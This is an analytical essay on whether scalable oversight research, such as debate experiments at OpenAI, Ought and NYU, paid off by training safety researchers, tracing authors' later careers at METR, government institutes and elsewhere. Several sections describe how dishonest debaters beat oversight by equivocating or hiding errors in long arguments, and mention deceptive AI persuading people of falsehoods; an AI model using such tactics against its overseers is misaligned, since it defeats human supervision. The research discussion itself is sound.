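# Researcher Training as a Return on Scalable Oversight Research

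## What is the argument that oversight research paid off in trained people?

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the human supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Researchers at AI companies and universities have worked on it for about a decade, but there is little sign that the companies building the most capable models use its methods in their products. The talent argument is that oversight projects were still worth funding because of the researchers they trained. Some of the people who worked on these projects went on to safety jobs at AI companies, independent evaluators and government institutes, and they may have learned their skills on the projects.

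### Supervising work one cannot check

Beth Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan that she ran sessions at OpenAI in which people debated hard physics problems. In rough outline, two debaters each defended one of two proposed answers and attacked the other, and a judge then picked a winner. The debaters had thought a good deal about physics and stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. The judges knew little physics and came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Barnes looked at what happened when people played to win, then changed the rules to favour honesty.

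In the full method, called debate, two copies of one AI model take the debaters' places, and the model is trained on the judge's verdicts, with a reward for winning. Researchers hope that honest argument becomes the winning strategy, because an opponent can expose a false claim. Barnes cautioned that a single transcript is good evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered.

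The physics judge's problem is a general one. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments for someone who does not understand the science. That person cannot tell the system how to improve the report, or even whether it is correct. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, argues that this matters for safety because many of the worst scenarios involving deceptive AI depend on a model convincing people of untrue things. A reliable way of getting true answers would help prevent those scenarios.

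Debate is closely related to task decomposition and weak-to-strong supervision. In task decomposition, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones. Barnes gives the example of where to go on holiday, which breaks down into the price of flights, the climate one likes and the state of one's passport. A model learns to answer the small questions, and the combined answers train the next model on the large one. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on labels from a weaker model, in the hope that the strong model will end up better than its labels. All three methods put a weaker overseer in charge of a stronger system, which is how *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the field. Each replaces a verdict the overseer cannot give with something the overseer can supply: a choice between two arguments, an answer to a small question, or a set of imperfect labels.

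Debate is also the easiest of these to try out on people. Barnes pointed out that a decomposition with thirty sub-questions needs thirty people, none of whom sees the whole problem, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. Debate experiments still take a lot of work. For one, Bowman's group hired a large part of New York University's competitive debate team, who came in for several hours a week over several months. The debaters had read a long story, and the judges had to answer questions about it from short excerpts that the debaters chose. Researchers running such a study have to recruit and coach the participants, set the incentives and work out whether the judges' answers mean anything. That work makes it plausible that an oversight project trains the people who run it, even if the method fails.

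### The complaint

The most recent version of the complaint comes from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They grant that the field has made progress in limited scenarios, but they know of "no documented case" in which a frontier lab uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI agents reliable, calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in real use.

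Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, is more critical in *What just happened?*, his history of the field. He writes that there were three proposals around 2018: Paul Christiano's iterated amplification (a form of task decomposition), Geoffrey Irving's debate, and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, which builds layers of learned evaluators on a base of human judgement. In Ngo's account, these ideas were "immediately decoupled" from what their inventors went on to build, which was reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the ratings are used to train it. If he is right, this split happened before any company had a finished method to reject.

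Neither version quite establishes waste. Companies do not publish everything they do, so a missing document is weaker evidence than a known refusal. Work on the methods also continues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests whether debate gives a weak judge better training labels than the alternatives do. A defender could say that oversight research is at an early stage, and that companies will want it once human reviewers can no longer check their models' work at all. That reply depends on the methods working, but the talent argument would hold even if no company ever used them.

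### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the talent argument needs four premises.

1. People who worked on oversight projects later joined safety teams.
2. They brought useful skills with them from those projects.
3. Without the projects they would not have joined, or they would have joined later or done the work less well.
4. The gain was larger than the same money and mentoring would have produced elsewhere.

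A list of former project members and their current employers supports only the first premise. Because the list is the easiest evidence to collect, people may be tempted to use it in place of evidence for the other premises. A hypothetical example shows how little the list proves.

Suppose an oversight project picks ten research assistants from 400 applicants, and five years later eight of the ten work on safety teams. If seven of those eight would have joined a safety team without the project, through another fellowship or a direct application, the project changed one career. The premise that the project made a difference is then true of only one of the eight people who fit the premise about where trainees went.

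The project's organisers might answer that eight in ten of their trainees ended up on a safety team, compared with only one in ten of the rejected applicants. Part of that gap is probably a selection effect, meaning that it comes from whom the organisers chose rather than from the training. They chose from 400 people and presumably took the ones they thought most likely to succeed, so much of the gap may have existed before the training began.

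Suppose the one person whose career did change took the only open post on a team, and the runner-up was just as good. The team is then no better off for her training, because an equally good candidate would have filled the job without her. This is called replacement. The field might still be better off if the runner-up went on to another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

The last premise depends on what else the same money and time could have achieved. Suppose the project cost a million dollars and took a year of a senior researcher's time. If a mentoring programme on another subject would have brought two additional people into the field with the same resources, the premise fails, even if the project gets full credit for the one career it changed.

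Recent figures suggest that selection and replacement are both plausible worries. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure based on its author's unpublished research, and that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026. Such low acceptance rates leave much room for selection, and the number of graduates makes it likelier that a vacancy has several good applicants. But the same essay reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. If organisers leave places empty because they cannot find enough strong candidates, then strong candidates are scarcer than the totals imply, and replacement is a weaker objection for the best of them. These figures also describe the market in 2026, whereas someone who left an oversight project in 2019 entered a much smaller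 field, where a vacancy may have had no other suitable applicant.

What would have happened without the research is the hardest part to establish, because nobody observes it. Ngo warns that people can easily convince themselves that a line of research made a difference, because the past might have gone many ways without it and they can focus on the ones that suit them. He is discussing research agendas, but the warning also applies to careers. A former assistant who says "I would never have got into this otherwise" is guessing, though the guess may be right.

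A more modest version of the argument is that an oversight project's findings had some value, and that the findings and the training together were worth more than any other use of the money. Many people who speak well of these projects may have this version in mind. It is considerably weaker, however, because someone who thinks the findings were worthless has no reason to accept it.

### Four things people call a talent effect

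People who say that a project "built talent" can mean at least four different things, and the objections above are stronger against some of these than others.

In the most literal sense, trained people are those who have learned a new skill. A research assistant who has never run a human-subject experiment learns to write instructions that participants understand and to notice when participants are gaming the rules. This supports the argument unless she would have learned the same skills just as quickly in the job she would otherwise have taken.

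A published paper is also a credential that shows hiring managers its author can finish a piece of research. But writing it may not have made her more capable, and if the team would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the paper only changed who got the job. The credential does some good when managers would otherwise struggle to tell strong candidates from weak ones, because it helps them make fewer bad hires.

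Contacts work in a similar way. A mentor hears of an opening and recommends someone the team would not have found, and that person gets the job. The field gains if that person fits the job unusually well. Otherwise, the introduction mainly moves one candidate ahead of another.

Earlier entry means, for example, that someone starts safety work in 2022 instead of 2024 because a project had a place for her. The gain is two years of her work, plus anything she learned in that time that she would not have caught up on later. Crediting the project with her whole later career would overstate its effect many times over, but two years can still be worth a lot in a field where models change as fast as they do in AI.

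A single programme usually supplies all of these at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. In late 2024, Anthropic announced a fellowship for safety research, with scalable oversight among its subjects. It offered six months of full-time research with mentors from Anthropic's staff, and aimed for every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It was also meant to help mid-career professionals move into the field. If one of those fellows later joins a safety team, we can't tell from the job alone whether the research practice, the paper, the mentor or the early start was responsible.

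### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone has written out the full talent argument for scalable oversight. The four premises are reconstructed from claims about related subjects. Most of those claims include only one or two of the premises.

The closest argument is about AI safety as a whole. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, writes that much of the work done before large language models may not have been directly useful, but that it "built crucial skills and career capital". By his account, this left a community ready to bring in many more people once AI drew wide attention in 2022. This resembles the talent argument for oversight research, in that the work is valued for the people it trained despite its disappointing output. His examples are a grant-making programme, university groups, an introductory course, research centres and a mentoring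 scheme, none of which is an oversight project. He calls the story simplified, and he does not estimate how many of the people would have joined without the earlier work.

Anthropic's announcement relates more closely to oversight. In it, Anthropic names fostering research talent as a purpose of the fellowship and lists a paper on debate among the results of earlier collaborations with outside researchers. But the announcement describes a plan for future training, and Anthropic does not claim in it that past oversight projects were worthwhile because of the people they trained.

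A more radical version of the argument appears in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay in favour of spending more on bringing people into the field. One reader suggested that recruiting newcomers would soon stop being worthwhile because AI systems would overtake them at research. Another replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety is "downstream of their research". The second reader gave no evidence for this. If it is true, it weakens the complaint about oversight, because unused results would be normal in safety research rather than a particular failing of debate.

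If research seldom matters, the talent argument would also be weaker, because most of the people whom oversight projects trained went on to do more research. Training them would seldom matter either, even if they trained others in turn, because someone eventually has to do work that is useful in itself. The commenter hints that this might happen in policy, public communication and evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can and will do. Anyone who defends the talent argument on those grounds has to show that oversight projects prepared people for those jobs in particular.

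## Where did the people who ran oversight experiments go?

Some people have gone from oversight projects to other safety work. Beth Barnes, who ran the physics debates at OpenAI, now leads an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, became chief scientist of a British government institute. But two careers prove little, because a search for successes leaves out the people who did something else. A fairer test is to pick the projects first and list everyone who signed the work before looking up where they went.

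### Five projects and their authors

Five projects together cover debate, task decomposition and weak-to-strong supervision. The oldest, a set of physics debates, ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) lists Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving as the main researchers. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, but had not reached that target when they wrote up the work.

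Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested task decomposition on arguments about film reviews (Ought, 2020). One expert read a review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that contradicted the claim. Other participants each saw one step of the argument and judged how likely it was to hold, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. With cut-offs chosen after seeing the data, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, compared with 55% when participants saw only the claim. Participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the gain disappeared with other cut-offs. William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans, Zachary Miller, Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller wrote the report.

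For the New York University project, Samuel Bowman's group hired student debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that judges who heard two debaters chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges who questioned a single expert, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time, were right 74% of the time. Of the paper's seven authors, David Rein also worked at Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Bowman also worked at Anthropic.

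*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was a follow-up that replaced the student debaters with AI models. Its human judges had not read the science-fiction stories being debated. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single AI adviser and 60% with no help. Of the ten authors, four listed University College London as their affiliation and four listed Anthropic. The other two, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, were in MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, which makes this the project on the list that most resembles a training scheme.

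*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) is included as a contrast. The project trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. All twelve authors worked at OpenAI, so the project cannot have brought any of them into a company that builds leading models. It also needed no human judges or debaters.

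The total is 38 people, counting Bowman once because his name is on two of the papers. The choice of projects still makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because all five led to a public write-up, and a project that failed halfway through would leave no author list to check.

Author lists also omit people who did much of the work. Twelve of the 19 people who debated and judged in New York were undergraduates from the debate team. At OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues thanked several paid debaters, including a Chris Painter. METR, the evaluation organisation that Barnes leads, had a policy director of that name when *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) discussed company safety policies. Nothing confirms that they are the same person, but if they are, counting only authors leaves out an example that would support the case for these projects.

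### What became of the 38

Professional pages confirm a job after the research for nine people. Barnes is founder and chief executive of METR, according to her METR page, *Beth Barnes*, and METR also lists Rein on its technical staff. Christiano advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he is cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. Jan Leike, who coauthored the weak-to-strong paper, co-leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to his *About me* page.

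The other four are less clear-cut. A March 2026 copy of Elicit's *Our team* lists Stuhlmüller as chief executive and Byun among the leaders of the company, which makes a research tool. NYU's undated page *Julian Michael* lists the New York paper's lead author as a research scientist still at the university. Ouyang was still at OpenAI in September 2022, when Scale AI (2022) advertised a talk by him.

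In the table, "not found" means we found no professional page confirming a later job. Several of these people have public careers that a fuller search would document, so "not found" is not evidence that someone left safety work.

| Author | Post at the time of the work | Latest post confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI debates, 2019** | | |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | Founder and chief executive, METR |
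| Paul Christiano | Head of alignment research, OpenAI | Senior adviser, Center for AI Standards and Innovation; board member, OpenAI Foundation |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | Cofounder and chief scientist, Resolution |
| Long Ouyang | OpenAI | Research scientist, OpenAI (2022) |
| **Ought, 2020** | | |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | President, Ought | Cofounder and chief executive, Elicit |
| Jungwon Byun | Chief operating officer, Ought | Leadership team, Elicit |
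| William Saunders | Machine-learning engineer, Ought | Not found |
| Ben Rachbach | Ought | Not found |
| Owain Evans | Board member and collaborator, Ought | Board member, Ought (2023); later job not found |
| Zachary Miller | Built infrastructure for Ought | Not found |
| **New York University, 2023** | | |
| Julian Michael | New York University | Research scientist, New York University (undated) |
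| Salsabila Mahdi | New York University | Not found |
| David Rein | New York University and Cohere | Technical staff, METR |
| Jackson Petty | New York University | Not found |
| Julien Dirani | New York University | Not found |
| Vishakh Padmakumar | New York University | Not found |
| Samuel Bowman (also 2024 paper) | New York University and Anthropic | Anthropic (2024); later job not found |
| **Persuasive debaters, 2024** | | |
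| Akbir Khan | University College London | Not found |
| John Hughes | Speechmatics (speech recognition) and MATS | Not found |
| Dan Valentine | MATS | Not found |
| Laura Ruis | University College London | Not found |
| Kshitij Sachan | Anthropic and Redwood Research (safety nonprofit) | Not found |
| Ansh Radhakrishnan | Anthropic | Not found |
| Edward Grefenstette | University College London | Not found |
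| Tim Rocktäschel | University College London | Not found |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic and FAR AI (safety nonprofit) | Not found |
| **Weak-to-strong, 2023** | | |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Co-lead of Alignment Science, Anthropic |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Collin Burns, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao, Pavel Izmailov, Manas Joglekar, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Ilya Sutskever, Jeff Wu | OpenAI | Not found |

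Twenty of the 38 were already at a frontier company, meaning one that builds the most capable models, when they did the research. Sixteen were at OpenAI, and Bowman, Sachan, Radhakrishnan and Perez were at Anthropic. The 18 outsiders include six each from Ought, New York University and the 2024 debate paper. The next table counts where each group went. Irving appears under government, where he went after working at AI companies, although he has since left it. Evans's board seat and Bowman's 2024 affiliation do not count as later jobs.

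| Where they went | Already at a frontier company (20) | Outsiders (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team at another frontier company | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluator | 1 | 1 |
| Government | 2 | 0 |
| Stayed at the same company | 1 | 0 |
| Academia | 0 | 1 |
| Products | 0 | 2 |
| Capabilities work | 0 | 0 |
| Not found | 15 | 14 |

Of the 38 authors, 21 (55%) have done safety research at a frontier company or worked for an evaluator or a government. This is almost no evidence that oversight research works as training, because 20 of the 21, all but Rein, were already at OpenAI or Anthropic when they did the research.

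The placement rate should count only moves made after the research. Five of the 38 people (13%) made such a move: Barnes, Christiano, Irving, Leike and Rein. Without the weak-to-strong paper, the count is four of 26 (15%). All five except Rein were already at a frontier company when they did the research. Excluding everyone who was already at one lowers the rate to one in 18 (6%).

All these rates are minimums. No later job is confirmed for 14 of the 18 outsiders, so the true share who joined a safety team could be anywhere from 1 in 18 (6%) to 15 in 18 (83%). The count of zero for capabilities work is just as uncertain, and it also depends on what counts as capabilities work. Ouyang later worked at OpenAI on InstructGPT, which used human feedback to make models follow users' instructions, and this could be classed as either safety research or product development.

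Some of the classifications are debatable too. Counting Cohere as a frontier company would make Rein an insider and leave no confirmed placement among the other 17. The 2024 paper lists only a university affiliation for Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, two senior academics. If either also worked at an AI company, the number of insiders is too low.

### Barnes: from debate to testing models

Barnes worked at DeepMind, another frontier company, before she joined OpenAI. Filan said on his podcast, AXRP (2021), that she had been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. She used scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, to forecast AI progress there. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hired her at OpenAI, where she ran the debates.

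The experiments went through several designs. At first, debaters made free-form statements for Mechanical Turk workers to judge, but the workers rushed. Barnes and colleagues found that debates still failed when the judges were clever, motivated people who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, so the researchers made each round focus on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point.

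The researchers next tried cross-examination, in which a debater could question several copies of an opponent, none of whom could consult the others, and show the judge any contradiction. With human debaters they had to approximate this, for example by having two people play each side. It helped, but according to Irving, a dishonest debater could still win with a long, complicated argument that contained an error neither side could locate. The honest debater might suspect a flaw, but the opponent would reply that anyone who knew of one should be able to point to it. Irving says that researchers still have no good solution.

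Besides working on debate at OpenAI, Barnes helped the company set safety targets and checked its code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to METR. Those checks are much closer to her present work than the physics debates are, so it is hard to say which experience led to METR.

Christiano, who had worked with Barnes on the debate experiments, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. METR began there in 2022 as an evaluations team under Barnes, according to a directory entry, DirJournal's *METR* (2026). The team tested GPT-4 before its release, as Barnes recalled in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She described the job as starting from a way AI could do serious harm, working out what a model would need to be able to do to cause it, and turning that into tasks that researchers can run and score.

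METR has since carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It also designed an early version of the policies under which a company strengthens its safeguards as its models become more capable, and many developers have adopted such policies.

METR also investigates incidents together with AI developers and publishes its findings. Of the outcomes connected with these five projects, its work with developers may have the most direct influence on frontier companies. But METR's connection to oversight research is through its founder's career, which is not enough to conclude that debate experiments produced METR.

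### Irving: from company teams to government and out again

Irving was well into his career when he proposed debate. He had worked on computational physics and geometry, including at the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital, and then co-led a project at Google Brain on proving theorems with neural networks, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. At OpenAI he led the Reflection Team, whose work included the debate experiments. He then led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

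Irving joined the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) in April 2024. He gives two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought that safety research was moving too slowly relative to AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought that technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of people, especially senior people, than safety teams at companies. All but one of the people he consulted agreed that the institute was the better choice. He adds that safety work at a company also speeds up AI progress, which had made him uneasy.

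When Irving arrived, most of the institute's technical work was testing models for dangerous capabilities. He spent most of his own time on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), particularly on the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

Irving has since left to start Resolution with colleagues from the institute's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to raise between $100 million and $150 million at first, and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Scalable oversight, including the theory of debate, is among its subjects. Irving has therefore kept working on much the same problem at companies, in a government and now at a nonprofit.

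Because he helped invent oversight research, he is a better example of a researcher who brings others into it, as he did with Barnes, than of one it trained. Resolution, though, does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, which its founders concede may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers.

Christiano's path is similar. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, after founding his nonprofit, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the job as designing and running tests of frontier models, especially for capabilities relevant to national security. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices. In his government role, he recuses himself from all model evaluations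 and from anything involving OpenAI. He too was an established researcher before the debate experiments began.

### Ought: from experiments to a product

Stuhlmüller was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, working on computational models of thought, before he started Ought. An early Ought staff page shows him on the board with Evans, then a postdoc at Oxford, and Christiano, then at OpenAI. Ought's mission was to use machine learning for questions that take careful thought, and its staff tested their ideas on people first.

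Ought's experiments grew quickly, from about 100 hours in total in the second half of 2018 to over 150 hours a week by October 2019, with more than 60 participants. By then Saunders and Byun had joined the staff, and Ought had also begun testing whether language models could break questions down in place of people. After the film-review experiment, Ought announced $3.8 million in donations, including about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and $900,000 from Christiano. Ought already described itself as a hybrid of research and product development.

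In September 2023 Ought spun off its product, Elicit, as a separate company. It sold Elicit its intellectual property, transferred most of its staff there, and kept a stake in the new business (Ought, 2023). Evans, Christiano and a third director, Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision with advice from lawyers and an independent valuation. They expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume work if Elicit made a profit for its investors.

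Ought's people did well by the usual standards of a start-up. Elicit, which finds scientific papers, extracts information from them and organises it, started with $9 million in funding. The company reported that more than 200,000 researchers were using it every month.

It is unclear whether they did well by the standards of the talent argument. Elicit took over Ought's aim of helping people reach good answers with machine learning, and a generous reader could count that as safety work. But Elicit is not a safety team at a frontier company, an evaluator or a government institute, and someone who funded Ought to staff such places would be disappointed by what is known so far. Only two of the six authors are confirmed at Elicit. It is not known where the other four went, and if even one of them made a career in safety, the picture would change considerably.

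### How far the first premise holds

At least five people went from oversight research to evaluators, governments or another company's safety team, so the first premise is true of them. But three of the five were hardly trainees. Irving and Christiano had helped invent the methods they were testing, and Leike had proposed recursive reward modelling and was already co-leading a large safety team at OpenAI when the weak-to-strong paper came out. All three might well have held senior safety posts regardless of how those experiments turned out.

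The outside researchers also had close ties to the labs. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes work on an agenda developed jointly at New York University and Anthropic. Its acknowledgements include Khan, Hughes, Valentine, Rein and Michael, alongside Leike and Irving. Bowman traces the same agenda back to the original debate proposal by Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, with later contributions from Barnes. The Ought and OpenAI teams also commented on each other's experiments. Because these ties were so close, a researcher's contacts may explain a later job just as well as the research does.

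That leaves Barnes and Rein as the confirmed cases who most resemble trainees. Classing Barnes as an insider may even understate the evidence for the talent argument, because Irving hired her into OpenAI and she ran the debates there, so oversight research may have brought her to the company. But neither was new to AI companies, since Barnes came from DeepMind and Rein already had a job at Cohere while he worked on the New York experiments.

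## Which skills did they carry into later work?

Barnes and Rein both went from debate experiments to measuring what AI models can do. Their old and new jobs are similar in several ways, and the second premise of the talent argument, that people brought useful skills with them, depends on that similarity. But similarity alone doesn't show that someone learned a skill on an oversight project, because people also learn to run experiments in economics departments and to write hard questions in language laboratories. A record from the time that connects the two jobs would help, as would a credible account from someone who did both.

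### Experiments on people

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for her work on debate, and that it was closer to "fiddling around".

Dishonest debaters exploited vague wording. For example, one question asked what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice at one point and the ice plus the air bubble inside it at another, which changed how much water the iceberg displaced. A judge who saw only one of these steps would have found nothing wrong. Although revising the rules after each dishonest win is a good way to find loopholes, it does not measure well how effective debate is.

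The New York debates were much closer to a conventional experiment. Michael and colleagues ran pilots in late 2022 to settle the rules, then collected debates from February to August 2023. They scored each judge with the formula log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended up 80% sure of an answer scored about −0.42 if it was right and −2.42 if it was wrong. On average, judges scored best by reporting exactly how sure they were. The penalty for each extra round discouraged them from continuing until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

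The researchers also looked for ways information might leak. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so judges saw neither speech until both debaters had submitted theirs. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story. The weak point was the comparison with a single expert, which the team added only in June 2023, four months after data collection began. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not perfectly control the differences between conditions.

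METR's best-known work also depends on studying people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures how difficult a task is for AI by how long it takes a person. It draws on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. For 21 tasks without a human time, the researchers estimated one.

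They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. h is the model's time horizon. It was about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

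The result depends heavily on whom the researchers time. Rein told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that timing random people would reveal little, because most of them would never do such tasks in real life. METR wanted people with relevant expertise who had not seen the task before. In a side experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. Barnes had faced a similar choice when she looked for judges who knew little physics, because testing debate with a judge who already knew the answer would have shown nothing about debate.

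The average time also leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. A task that most people fail can therefore look short if the few who finish it are quick. Rein said that using the failures properly would take more attempts per task, and perhaps a statistical method from medicine that handles incomplete observations.

METR's other large human study is a randomized trial of whether AI helps programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

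The researchers defined the tasks before the coin flip, which removed an obvious source of error. Other studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, but AI can raise both counts without more getting done, since it may write longer code or lead people to split a job into smaller parts. The researchers also recorded the developers' screens and found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

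Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, 34 economists predicted an average saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

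| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR does not trust the new figures much. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse. The developers and tasks that AI could help most were therefore missing, which makes AI look less useful than it is. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026, but it calls the data "very weak evidence" of how much.

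A survey avoids that problem but relies on people's impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew how far people had misjudged the effect before.

Someone who has run debates would recognise much of this, since participants in both settings respond to the rules in ways that spoil the result. Two of the trial's four authors, Barnes and Rein, had run debate experiments. But Joel Becker and Nate Rush led the trial, and neither is an author on any of the five oversight projects. Becker's background is in academic economics, according to METR's *Joel Becker*. The conference organiser AI Engineer says he studied econometrics at Bristol and was a research fellow at Harvard and the National Bureau of Economic Research before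 doing graduate research in economics at New York University. Random assignment, paid forecasts and regression are ordinary tools in economics, so the trial's design more likely came from there than from debate.

The case is somewhat better for the timing of experts, which depends heavily on choosing people with the right amount of knowledge. RE-Bench, one of the sets of tasks in that study, also lists a William Saunders as an author, and an engineer of that name worked on Ought's film-review experiment. If they are the same person, a third member of the oversight projects later worked on comparing AI with people. But an author list doesn't show who made which decision, or where they learned to make it.

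### Questions that a judge cannot look up

In the New York debates, the judges' ignorance was artificial. The researchers kept the story from them, and anyone who read it for half an hour would have had little need of the debaters. Bowman wrote in his 2023 slides that the group wanted to test debate where "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters". That required a harder benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers).

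Rein led the work on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which the group released in 2023. People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Other specialists in the same subfield then tried each question, to check that an expert could answer it. Finally, skilled people from a different science tried it with full use of the web. Bowman explained that search engines helped so little because the questions generally combined difficult concepts with practical know-how that people rarely write down.

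The last group stood in for the judge of a debate. They averaged more than half an hour per question and answered 34% correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which used GPQA in its own tests. Guessing would have given 25%, while the experts scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for errors they recognised afterwards. If a judge scored well above 34% after listening to a debate, the debate would probably explain the improvement.

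An expert score of 65% also means that some of the official answers may be wrong. In a debate experiment, a wrong official answer would penalise a judge for accepting a true argument. The GPQA Diamond subset reduces this risk. It contains only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, which leaves 198 of the 448.

Bowman told his audience that full demonstrations with AI debaters on GPQA's questions would have to wait for better models. Meanwhile, developers used the questions to show how good their models were, and GPQA became well known for that. GPT-4 scored 39% with web search in 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models took about two years to saturate GPQA, meaning their scores got too close to the maximum to tell the best ones apart. He thought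 two years was impressive for a benchmark that predates current reasoning models, and noted how much expert effort had gone into it.

By late 2025 developers were routinely publishing their GPQA Diamond results, and Epoch AI could check them against its own. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%. GPT-6 Astra now has the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs *GPQA Diamond* on new models.

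The link between oversight and later work is well documented in this case. Bowman explained the reason for GPQA in 2023, before Rein became known for his work at METR. Rein, Michael, Bowman, Jackson Petty and Julien Dirani, five of the seven people who wrote the New York debate paper, also co-wrote GPQA. The GPQA questions came out of the oversight project, and building them was evaluation work.

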